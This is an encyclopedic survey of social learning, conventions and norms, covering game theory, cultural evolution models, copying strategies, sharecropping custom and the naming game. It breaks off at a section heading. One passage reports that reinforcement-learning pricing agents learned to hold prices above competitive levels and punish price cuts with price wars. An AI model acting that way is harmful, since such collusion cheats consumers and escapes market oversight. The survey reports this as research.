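# Social learning and the evolution of norms in human and artificial agent populations

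## What are social learning, conventions and norms?

Social learning is learning by observing other individuals, interacting with them, or using things they have made. People learn in this way to speak their neighbours' language, cook local dishes and greet strangers as others around them do. Much of what they learn remains optional, but some of it becomes binding because others approve of those who comply and punish those who don't. Anthropologists, economists, philosophers and psychologists have long studied how behaviour spreads and becomes binding, and computer scientists now study the same processes in populations of artificial agents.

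### Learning alone and learning from others

A child who finds out that a stove is hot by touching it has learnt individually, by trial and error, while a child who finds out by seeing her brother snatch his hand away has learnt socially. *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information in wild jays*, a study of bird behaviour, also counts learning from another animal's products as social learning. By that definition, someone who follows a trodden path or cooks from a recipe book is learning socially too.

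The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes imitation, in which the learner copies an action, from emulation, in which the learner pursues the same goal by any means. Children sometimes imitate even steps that plainly do nothing, which may help them acquire rituals, or skills whose workings a beginner cannot see. People also teach, and most accounts treat teaching as the other half of the same process. Cultural transmission is the passing of behaviour, beliefs or skills from one individual to another through social learning.

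### A well, a road and a queue

Members of a group can all behave the same way without any social cause. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses animals in a dry landscape that all drink at one water source. This pattern is a mere regularity, because the landscape produces it and each animal would drink there even if the others did not exist.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour, such as driving on the left, that people reproduce because others have followed it, where another pattern could have served. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his analysis requires that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative pattern that people would have been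 content to follow if the others had. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Many critics find that too demanding. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak it by convention, whatever they believe about the alternatives.

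Environment and convention can both shape the same practice. Where harvests may fail, sharecropping spreads the risk between landowner and labourer, which helps explain why it is common, but the weather does not determine how they divide the crop. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages in which nearly everyone in a village used the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

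Queueing is a norm, a standard of behaviour that the members of a group share and uphold through approval or disapproval. Any act that expresses such approval or disapproval, such as a frown or a fine, is a sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, body language, open criticism, gossip, ostracism and violence among the ways people enforce norms. Queueing needs enforcement because a person who pushes in at the bus stop gets a seat. Drivers don't need others' disapproval to keep to the correct side of the road, because a driver who strays gains nothing and may die.

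The same behaviour can be both a convention and a norm. Police officers fine people for driving on the wrong side of the road, for example. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, since anyone who breaks a convention goes against what others expect and want. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that a group could in principle keep up a convention for ever without anyone thinking that people *ought* to follow it.

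### Two small games

Game theory gives a precise way to describe the difference between the road and the queue. A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice.

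Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination game, because each player does best by matching the others and more than one match is stable. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents the version with two options as Lewis's central example. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

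If both drivers keep left, each gets 1, and either would drop to 0 by switching alone. The same holds if both keep right. If they choose different sides, either could gain by switching, so a mismatch cannot last. In a third equilibrium both toss a coin, but this is fragile because as soon as one driver leans slightly towards the left, the other does better by always keeping left. That leaves two stable outcomes, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either.

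The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. Two people can each cooperate, at some cost to themselves, or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for the column player. So the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

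Sanctions can change this. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator brings disapproval that hurts as much as a loss of 1.5. Cheating a cooperator now yields 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. (Any penalty above 1 would have this effect.) Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a lone cooperator among defectors still gets 0, so the dilemma has become a coordination game. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has argued that norms in general make this change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out her account, in which the change can come from people's respect for one another's expectations as well as from fear of punishment. Why anyone would punish is a separate puzzle, because showing disapproval also leaves the punisher somewhat worse off.

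### Evolution without genes

The games show which outcomes can last, but not how a population reaches one. To explain that, many researchers turn to a kind of evolution that doesn't require genes. Darwin's explanation of adaptation requires that individuals differ in ways that affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents in those ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that the explanation works whatever causes the resemblance. Children can resemble their parents by learning skills from them as well as by inheriting their genes.

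Cultural evolution is the idea that culture changes by such a process. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, describes social transmission as an inheritance system that runs alongside the genetic one and has more channels. People get their genes from two parents, but they take their habits from teachers, friends, books and the internet, so a habit can spread even if the people who have it leave fewer descendants. In nineteenth-century Italy, for example, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to two. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two founders of the field, argued that women picked up the preference for small families from their peers and from women of their mothers' generation. Their model also showed that copying the most common preference would not have been enough to produce this change. Women must have been ready to adopt the new preference while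 few people around them held it.

The simplest mathematical version has people copy those who do better. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, works through it for a large population in which each person follows habit A or habit B. Everyone plays one game against a random partner and notes the payoff. Then chance picks out one person, and a second person for them to look at. If the second did better, the first switches to the second's habit with a probability proportional to the gap between their payoffs. If not, nothing happens. Write P for the share of the population with habit A, a and b for the current average payoffs of the two habits, and d for the largest gap possible between an A player's payoff and a B player's. As the population grows very large, the share changes at the rate

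dP/dt = P(1 − P)(a − b) / d

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. Each person gets, on average, one chance to copy per unit of time. The equation includes the factor P(1 − P) because P changes only when a person of one kind copies a person of the other.

The equation also describes drivers choosing a side of the road. If a share P keeps left, a left-hand driver meets another left-hand driver with probability P and so earns P on average, while a right-hand driver earns 1 − P. The largest payoff gap d is 1, so P changes at the rate P(1 − P)(2P − 1). This rate is positive when P is above one half and negative when P is below it, so the side that most drivers start on becomes the convention. A population that starts with 60 per cent on the left passes 90 per cent after about four units of time, and one that starts at 40 per cent falls below 10 per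 cent in the same time.

With the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn 2P on average and defectors earn 1 + 2P. Defectors always earn 1 more, and d is 3, so cooperation shrinks at the rate P(1 − P)/3. If nine in ten people cooperate at the start, only one in ten does after about 13 units of time. This happens simply because people copy others who seem to be doing well, without anyone reasoning about equilibria or intending any harm.

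The replicator equation holds only if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and the chance of copying rises linearly with the payoff gap. Fontanari notes that some popular copying rules break the second condition and do not lead to the equation.

People also copy what is common, without checking how well it works. Suppose 70 per cent of a population eats with chopsticks and the rest with forks. If each newcomer copies one person at random, on average 70 per cent of the newcomers will use chopsticks too. Conformist transmission means copying the majority behaviour with a probability greater than its share of the population. A newcomer who watches three people at random and does what most of them do will pick up chopsticks with a probability of about 78 per cent. If this continues over several generations, forks disappear, even if they are just as good.

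### Artificial learners

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It receives a description of its situation, acts, and gets a numerical reward. A training procedure then makes actions that led to more reward more likely in similar situations. On its own, such an agent learns only individually, but its situation becomes social when other agents' choices affect its reward. In a 2020 experiment that Anagnou and Salge describe, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had such agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. The exact prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

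Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. They usually then train it further, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. To make a language model agent, also known as a generative agent, engineers add software that describes a situation to the model in words, includes notes on what has happened so far, and carries out the action named in the model's reply.

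An agent built on a language model stores what it knows in its weights and its context. Its weights hold what it learned in training, and in most systems they stay fixed while the agent is working. Its context is the text it is currently given, including instructions, the conversation and notes on past events. If the agent reads in its context that people in a certain town drive on the left, it can act on this for as long as the sentence stays there. It knows what a road is and that collisions are bad from its weights, so it can use that knowledge in any town.

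The distinction matters for norms because sanctions work only on an agent with a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about and that others can affect in order to influence it. Anagnou and Salge observe that a stake can come from an instruction or from training. An instruction to collect as many points as possible creates a stake that lasts only as long as the instruction, while a tendency to please the user or side with a majority comes from training and persists across contexts. If learning from what others have made counts as social learning, a language model has already done a great deal of it in training, before it interacts with anyone.

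### Which populations have norms?

Scholars do not agree on what a norm is. Bicchieri defines social norms by expectations. People follow a social norm because they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should. Others, including the political scientist Robert Axelrod, define norms by sanctions. On this view, a norm exists where people usually act in a certain way and others punish them when they don't. The theory of appropriateness, a general account of how people judge what a situation calls for, also defines norms by sanctions. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) start from observable group behaviour and define what they call normative regularities as "socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community". Communities can maintain these patterns through rewards, such as inclusion and status, as well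 as punishment.

Each approach has cases it handles badly. Bicchieri's requires people to form beliefs about other people's beliefs. According to Andrews and colleagues, most developmental psychologists think this ability appears at about four and a half years of age, so younger children would follow no norms at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the sanction view because people often keep to a norm even when nobody could catch them breaking it. It also describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who went out alone to avoid sharing their catch. Their sharing norm showed mainly in their efforts to avoid situations where it applied, which is a problem for any definition that starts from visible behaviour. The behavioural approach can also be too broad. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat those that fall out of line, and Andrews and colleagues accept this as a norm.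 Anagnou and Salge are stricter and require that different communities in similar conditions could settle on different patterns, which would presumably rule out the crickets.

For artificial populations, the choice of definition can determine, before anyone runs an experiment, whether the agents have a norm. Calvano's pricing agents follow a stable pattern and punish departures from it, so they have a norm by Axelrod's definition. By Bicchieri's, they have one only if each program has beliefs about what the others think it ought to charge, and it would be odd to attribute such beliefs to a simple price-setting program. Language model agents are harder to classify because they write fluently about what others expect of them, but researchers dispute whether they hold beliefs about those expectations. Researchers can avoid this dispute with behavioural tests of whether the pattern persists when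 the agents can no longer reward or punish one another.

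## When does it pay to learn from others, and whom should a learner copy?

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that a population whose members can copy doesn't necessarily do better than one whose members can't, even though copying usually takes less effort than finding things out alone.

### Rogers's paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members learn in one of two ways. In a simplified version of his model, one behaviour suits the environment in each generation and has a payoff of 1, while every other behaviour has a payoff of 0. Individual learners always find the right behaviour by trial and error, but this reduces their payoff to 1 − c. Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation, with no such reduction. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and when it does,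 the old behaviour's payoff drops to 0. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their parents' way of learning.

How well a social learner does depends on how many others are copying. Write x for the share of social learners and R for the chance that a social learner gets the behaviour right. The person copied was an individual learner with probability 1 − x, and therefore right, or a social learner with probability x, and then right with probability R. The environment must also have stayed the same since, which has probability 1 − u. Once R has settled down, it satisfies

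R = (1 − u)(1 − x + xR), so R = (1 − u)(1 − x) / (1 − x(1 − u))

Take c = 0.3 and u = 0.1. Individual learners earn 0.7 whatever the others do. The first social learner copies someone who was certainly right and earns 0.9 on average, so copying spreads. When half the population copies, a copier earns 0.82, and if nine in ten did, a copier would earn only 0.47, because most would be copying people who had copied others, and the information would often be out of date. The two ways of learning do equally well when R = 1 − c, which happens at

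x = 1 − u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)) = 1 − 0.07/0.27 ≈ 0.74

So about 74 per cent of the population become social learners, and everyone earns 0.7 on average, the same as before anyone could copy. Only 78 per cent of the population now behave correctly, down from 100 per cent, and this loss cancels everything they save on learning. If the environment becomes steadier and u falls to 0.05, the share of social learners rises to 88 per cent, but the average payoff is still 0.7.

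*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the copiers as free riders, who use information without producing any and multiply until free riding no longer gives them an advantage. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the model to people who learn from AI systems, and *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies it to language models trained on other models' output.

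People plainly depend on culture, so Rogers asked what his model had left out rather than concluding that human culture is useless. He named four omissions: the snerdwumps in his model don't prefer to copy successful individuals, don't favour useful behaviours, never improve what they copy, and never choose how to learn based on the information they have.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

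Adding the last of these is enough to remove the paradox. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) introduced the critical learner, who copies first and turns to trial and error only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose everyone learns like this and can tell at once whether a behaviour works. Copying then fails only when the environment has just changed. With the same numbers as before, everyone earns 1 in nine generations out of ten and 0.7 in the tenth, an average of 0.97. A pure copier among them would average 0.9 and a pure individual learner 0.7, so neither could spread. *Rogers paradox a solution* simulated 1,000 individuals for 200 generations and found that critical learners displaced almost everyone else and earned more than a population of individual learners would have.

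Enquist and colleagues also allowed for copying errors and failed trial and error. Critical learning remained stable unless copying was highly unreliable, the environment changed very often, or copying took much more effort than learning alone. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* also considers learners that try alone first and copy only after failing. Because these learners always start with trial and error, their method makes most sense where trial and error takes little effort but often fails. The same study places learners in a landscape, where pure copying can sometimes spread even though it lowers the average payoff.

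People may also decide, before trying anything, whether to copy others. A hunter who happens to see a wounded polar bear leave a particular track learns what that track means with almost no effort, while others would struggle to work it out. Boyd and Richerson modelled learners who trust their own observations when these are clear and copy when they are not. This raises the average payoff because people then learn alone mainly when it is easy and reliable.

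### Whom to copy

Finding out whether a practice works can be slow or dangerous. On some Fijian islands, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain fish, which can contain toxins. A woman could test the rule only by risking her own health and her baby's, so it is easier for her to judge whom to trust than to judge which fish are safe. According to Boyd and colleagues, women who share the taboos explain them in different ways, and the taboos persist because women learn them selectively from prestigious women.

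Biologists call a rule about when or whom to copy a social learning strategy. Laland (2004), in *Social learning strategies*, pointed out that most studies of copying in animals had never examined which rule the animals followed. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* counts at least 26 that researchers have documented since the 1980s. Five come up again and again:

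- **Copy the majority.** If people tend to keep habits that work, a common habit is more likely than a rare one to be useful.
- **Copy the successful.** An archer can copy the bow that shoots furthest without knowing why it does. She may also copy its colour, which does no harm.
- **Copy the prestigious.** Learners who can't observe success directly can watch whom others defer to. This works badly when the prestige comes from something else, as when a basketball player advertises underwear.
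- **Copy people like yourself.** What works for someone of the same age, sex or occupation is more likely to work for you.
- **Copy when uncertain.** A traveller who knows the local buses ignores the crowd, and one who doesn't follows it.

### Fashions and majorities

First names show what copying does when no option is better than another. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* treats baby names, dog breeds and pottery motifs as neutral in this way. Suppose that the parents of 100 babies each copy the name of a random baby born the year before. A name with five bearers will have five again on average, but chance will often make it three or seven. A name with one bearer has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing the next year. Eventually a few names become common and most die out by chance alone, and if some parents invent new names, the turnover never ends. To show that parents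 favour popular names, a researcher therefore has to find a pattern that random copying would not produce.

Conformist transmission does more than add to the luck. In 1985 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed an equation for it, which *Conformity in mate choice* sets out. If a share p of the population has habit A and everyone else has habit B, a learner adopts A with probability p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The number D, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of conformity. Over one generation of learners, the share with habit A therefore changes by

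change in p = D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Starting from p = 0.6, the product p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. The share rises to 64.8 per cent with D = 1 and to 62.4 per cent with D = 0.5, and it stays at 60 per cent with D = 0. D = 1 describes a newcomer who watches three people at random and does what most of them do. The increases get larger at first, and with D = 1 the share passes 97 per cent in the fifth generation. Even weak conformity eventually brings everyone to the habit that was more common at the start, as *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows with a slightly different formula.

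Apart from D, this expression is the same as the one for drivers choosing a side of the road. The drivers switched because a mismatch hurt them, whereas the conformists gain nothing by matching. A group can therefore settle on chopsticks as firmly as on driving on the left, even though eating with a fork harms nobody. Several theories of how punishment persists rely on this effect. But it also means that a better habit that only 5 per cent of people have will become rarer unless learners give some weight to results.

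It is less certain that people copy in this way than the equation's popularity suggests. Researchers have often inferred conformity from an S-shaped curve, in which learners adopt a habit at a rate below its share of the population when it is rare and above that share when it is common. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated populations of 100 and found that the curve can appear without conformist bias. It appeared when everyone copied at random from the same five people, because a small group is usually more uniform than the whole population. It also appeared when learners preferred one option. Some laboratory experiments show people following majorities disproportionately, but the participants usually saw a tally of others' choices on a screen. Children stop following the majority when a minority seems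 better informed.

### A tournament of learners

Theorists had examined only a few simple copying rules, so a group of researchers offered a prize of €10,000 for the best one. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, received 104 entries, each a set of instructions for simulated agents. The agents lived in a world with 100 possible behaviours, most of which paid little and a few of which paid a lot. Payoffs changed at random from time to time. In each round, an agent could make one of three moves:

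- Innovate, which taught it a new behaviour at random, with its exact payoff;
- Observe, which showed it what another agent was doing, with some errors;
- Exploit, which used a behaviour it already knew.

Agents earned payoffs only when they played Exploit, so they earned nothing in rounds they spent learning. In each round, every agent had a one in fifty chance of dying. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which inherited their parent's strategy. The strategies entered in the tournament first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under many different conditions.

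Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap designed the winning strategy, discountmachine. It learnt almost entirely by observing others, and it gave older information less weight. Suppose that each payoff has a 5 per cent chance of changing each round, the average payoff is 4, and an agent learnt ten rounds ago of a behaviour with a payoff of 20. The chance that this payoff hasn't changed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the strategy would value the behaviour at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 4 = 13.6. It used such estimates to decide whether another round of learning was worth the lost payoff.

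The organisers had not expected copying to do so well. Observing took as much time as innovating and was less accurate, and in 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage the agent learned no new behaviour. Copying won because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Observers therefore sampled behaviours that other agents had already selected, whereas innovators got one at random. Under the tournament's payoff distribution, the better of two random behaviours has on average one and a half times the payoff of a single random one. Social learning did badly when Rendell and colleagues removed this filtering. They also made discountmachine learn only by innovating, and it came last among the finalists.

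Free riding still occurred in the tournament, however. Strategies that won against others tended to earn less when the whole population used them, and strategies that only observed relied on copying errors or other strategies for new behaviour. The agents also couldn't tell one another apart, so the tournament could not test rules such as copying prestigious individuals. In more recent simulations, *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that social learning is most advantageous for learners with intermediate capacity, and that copying harms some learners.

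### How much do people copy?

In laboratory tasks, people generally copy others less than would maximise their payoffs. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several independent research groups have found this. As its title indicates, the amount of copying also varies between cultures.

Individuals differ even more in how often they copy. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 225 people answered 100 quiz questions in groups and could copy one another. Sixty-eight never copied, only 19 copied on more than half the questions, and one copied 96 times. In the groups where people had information about others' success, those who copied more scored higher. Copying was also concentrated on a few people. Five participants were copied more than 40 times each, while 91 were never copied.

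In online programming contests, by contrast, entrants copied heavily. They could see everyone's code and knew whose was winning. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that only 3.8 per cent of entries consisted of at least half new lines, and that half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader's. A quiz player may trust her own memory, but few programmers can write something better than the leading entry from scratch. The difficulty of the task and the ease of seeing what works probably explain much of the contrast.

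Experience may explain some of the rest. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people acquire rules such as copying the majority through ordinary reward learning, by finding out which social cues have led to rewards. If so, people with different experiences should copy differently. Being in a group can also change how much people explore for themselves. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes experiments in which participants tried fewer unfamiliar options when they could watch others. The free-rider argument predicts this result, but the overall evidence is mixed.

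### Copying steps that do nothing

Young children can seem much less choosy. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied even the actions that visibly had no effect on the reward, which researchers call over-imitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, later studies found it in several cultures and in adults, whereas chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skipped the useless steps. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy such steps more faithfully than preschool children.

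One explanation for over-imitation, the copying of useless actions, is that participants want to please the experimenter. *Social Learning in the Real-World* tested this at a zoo, where a person who appeared to be another visitor opened a transparent box once, including some useless actions, and walked away. Most children and adults who then tried the box repeated the useless actions, although they didn't know they were in an experiment. Pressure from an experimenter is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* discusses another possibility, that children mistake the useless steps for necessary ones. It also found that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls across cultures, which suggests that over-imitation is not one fixed reflex.

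Over-imitation seems to conflict with the finding that quiz players hardly copied anyone. A contribution to Cognition and Culture's *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club* suggests that the conflict may partly be one of emphasis, since few researchers think that people copy blindly or that they reinvent everything. The tasks also differ, because a quiz player has some idea of the answer, while a child with an unfamiliar box has reason to assume that an adult's actions serve a purpose.

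### Building on what others have learnt

That assumption is most useful where people depend on skills they don't understand. In cumulative culture, each generation improves on what it has copied, until people have tools and practices that none of them could have invented alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, explain why most animal traditions don't develop this way. Suppose early humans spend time near others making stone flakes and, surrounded by suitable stones, discover for themselves how to do it. The habit persists, but any better technique is lost when its inventor dies, because every learner starts from scratch. Learners who watch the technique itself can copy it and then improve on it.

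Boyd and Richerson also give a reason why the ability is rare. A mind equipped for this kind of learning lowers an individual's fitness unless it brings a large enough benefit, and the main benefit is access to a stock of improved skills. The first individuals to have the ability would find no such stock to learn from.

Arctic history shows how much people can depend on these skills. In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's well-equipped expedition at King William Island, and all his men eventually died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and survived, having learnt from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals. Franklin's men had other troubles, perhaps including lead poisoning, so Boyd and colleagues' second case is stronger evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of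 Greenland, and the survivors lost the skills to make kayaks and bows. They knew the country and remembered the tools, but went without them for about 40 years, until migrants arrived from Baffin Island.

A later tournament, reported in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024), gave agents a fourth move, Refine, which raised the payoff of a known behaviour. Everyone benefited when behaviours were refined, but refining rarely benefited the agent who did it, since others could copy the result. Cownden and Lillicrap won again, with a strategy that refined only when the likely gain was worth the lost time. Once behaviours were highly refined, an agent that copied once and never learnt again could outcompete cleverer ones, because almost anything it copied was good. Miu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain over-imitation. In their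 simulations, refinement also left populations with very few different behaviours, unlike most human societies. They attribute the difference partly to varied local conditions and migration.

### Do traditions last because people copy them accurately?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks accounts like these overstate the role of copying. In his view, people rarely reproduce what they see or hear. They reconstruct it from fragments, using what they already know and what comes naturally to them. Their changes tend towards the same forms, called cultural attractors. For example, someone who retells a rambling ghost story will probably keep the ghost and drop the weather. If each retelling closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the attractor, about half the original distance is gone after three retellings. The story then stays much the same, although nobody has memorised it.

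Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied that a population can still copy accurately when individuals do not. Suppose, for example, that everyone starts with the same one of two possible habits, but learners misread one demonstration in five. If each learner copies one person, the original habit falls to 80 per cent of the population in the first generation and 68 per cent in the second, and eventually drifts to an even split. If each learner instead watches five people and adopts what most of them seem to be doing, the original habit levels off at about 85 per cent. Learners make mistakes just as often, but their other observations usually outnumber the mistaken ones.

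The two explanations differ most clearly when groups start with different forms of a tradition. If shared attractors keep a tradition stable, groups with similar minds and surroundings should move towards the same form, while copying can preserve an arbitrary difference for a long time. Real cases can involve both. Around 1900 the Polar Inuit still used broad kayaks like those of the Baffin Islanders who had reintroduced the kayak to them, which shows the influence of copying. Over the next half century their design moved back towards the slim West Greenland type. That change could have come from builders repeatedly adjusting the design in the same direction, as Sperber would expect, or from hunters copying whichever kayaks performed best.

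## How do shared conventions arise and change without a designer?

A slim kayak may be faster than a broad one, but any sound would work equally well as a name for it, as long as other people used it too. People can't have agreed on their first words at a meeting, because they would have needed a language to hold one. Bertrand Russell illustrated this problem by imagining a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow.

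### A problem that keeps coming back

David Lewis thought that conventions could arise without explicit agreement. He described a convention as a self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a phone call cuts out. If both people ring back, they get the engaged tone, and if both wait, they never finish talking. Each would rather the other paid for the call, so the one who rings back gets a payoff of 1, the one who waits gets 2, and both get 0 if they do the same thing. If both remember that the original caller rang back last time and it worked, each has a reason to expect the same again and to act accordingly. The person who waits does better under this rule, but neither can gain by breaking it alone.

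This explains why a convention lasts once everyone knows the precedent. But a large town has thousands of precedents, many of which conflict, and each resident has seen only a few.

### Samples and mistakes

The economist H. Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), showed that people can arrive at a convention even so, without Lewis's common knowledge and with very little reasoning. His model repeats four steps:

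1. Chance brings two people together to play a coordination game.
2. Each looks at a random sample of what others have done recently.
3. Each chooses the action that would pay best against a partner who behaves like the sample. Game theorists call this a best response.
4. Now and then, somebody chooses at random instead, perhaps from carelessness or curiosity.

Suppose two people who both play A get 3 each, two who both play B get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If a share p of the sample played A, then playing A yields 3p on average and playing B yields 2(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.4. In a town where everyone plays B, people therefore start to switch to A when mistakes have raised A's share of their samples to 40 per cent, while a switch from A to B requires B's share to reach 60 per cent.

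That difference matters a great deal when mistakes are rare. With samples of ten and one mistake in every hundred plays, the chance that a sample contains four mistakes is about two in a million, and the chance that it contains six is about two in ten billion. Either convention can collapse, but B collapses roughly ten thousand times as often, so in the long run the town plays A almost all the time. If only one play in a thousand is a mistake, the ratio rises to a million. Young calls a convention that prevails in this way stochastically stable. However, a town that starts with B may keep it for generations.

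The convention that prevails isn't always the best one for everybody. In Young's *Social Norms* (2007), two kinds of money compete, and people can also wear them as jewellery. Suppose that tokens are worth 5 to each person when both use them, and nothing otherwise. Silver is worth 2 as money when both use it, plus 2 as jewellery whatever the other person does. Everyone would be better off if they all used tokens, with 5 each instead of 4. But if a share p of people use tokens, tokens are worth 5p on average and silver is worth 2 + 2(1 − p), so tokens are the better choice only when p is above 57 per cent. Silver is the better choice when only 43 per cent or more of people use it. It prevails because it is what game theorists call risk-dominant, the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what others will accept.

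Which convention people settle on depends on how they learn. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille considers people who interact only with their neighbours and imitate the most successful of them. Under certain conditions, they are very likely to settle on the better convention even though it is riskier.

### Half the crop

Young has tested his ideas mainly on sharecropping. *The Economics of Convention* (1996) uses a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, in which similar villages had different contract terms. His model predicts such differences because each village has its own history of accidents. It also predicts uniform terms within a village, since a landlord who proposes unusual terms will have trouble finding a tenant who accepts them.

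In West Bengal in the mid-1970s, about two-thirds of rice sharecropping contracts split the crop equally between landlord and tenant, and an earlier study had found that this division was common whatever the soil. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) examines 935 sharecropping contracts from Illinois, where farmers ran large, mechanised businesses and tradition might seem a less likely explanation. In the north of the state, about 95 per cent of the contracts split the crop equally, although the best farms in a county were often nearly twice as productive as the worst. In the south, where the land is poorer on average, most tenants took two-thirds or three-fifths of the crop.

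Southern tenants needed a larger share because their soil was poorer, but they usually got more than northern tenants even on land of the same quality. Better-paid jobs elsewhere don't explain this either, because southern wages were lower. Young and Burke also checked whether landlords compensated through other contract terms, such as supplying less seed or fertiliser, but those terms varied too little to make up the difference. A single-year survey cannot rule out an unmeasured cause shared by all the farms in a region, but such a cause would be unlikely to produce exactly halves, thirds and fifths.

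Young's model also suggests why equal shares are so common. Suppose a landlord and a tenant can agree on terms that pay them 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, and get nothing if they propose different terms. Where the first terms are customary, tenants do better by proposing the last once more than one in six landlords propose them. Where equal terms are customary, neither side gains by switching to other terms until more than three in eight people on the other side propose them. Young (1996) explains in *Social Coordination and Social Change* that a one-sided custom is easy to dislodge because the people who do badly under it have little to lose.

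### The naming game

Young's people choose the best response to a sample. Agents in the naming game, which Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues put into its standard form in 2006, don't calculate payoffs at all. Each agent has a store of words for the same object, and all the stores are empty at the start. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
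2. The speaker picks a word at random from its store, or invents one if the store is empty.
3. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the exchange fails and the hearer adds the word to its store.
4. If the hearer does have it, the exchange succeeds and both agents delete all their other words.

A population playing the naming game can settle on one word because agents keep learning new words from failed exchanges, and a later success can make them drop the word they had. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that if agents stuck for good to the first word they matched on, the population would not converge, because different pairs start with different words.

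A short calculation shows how this produces agreement once only two words are left. Write x for the share of agents with only the first word, y for the share with only the second, and z for the share with both. In a large population, where each agent speaks once per unit of time on average,

d(x − y)/dt = z(x − y)

If one word is slightly more common than the other, its lead grows for as long as some agents hold both. An agent with both is more likely to meet someone who knows only the more common word, and so to delete the rarer one. An exactly even split could last in theory, but in a finite population random variation soon breaks it.

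### Strangers naming a face

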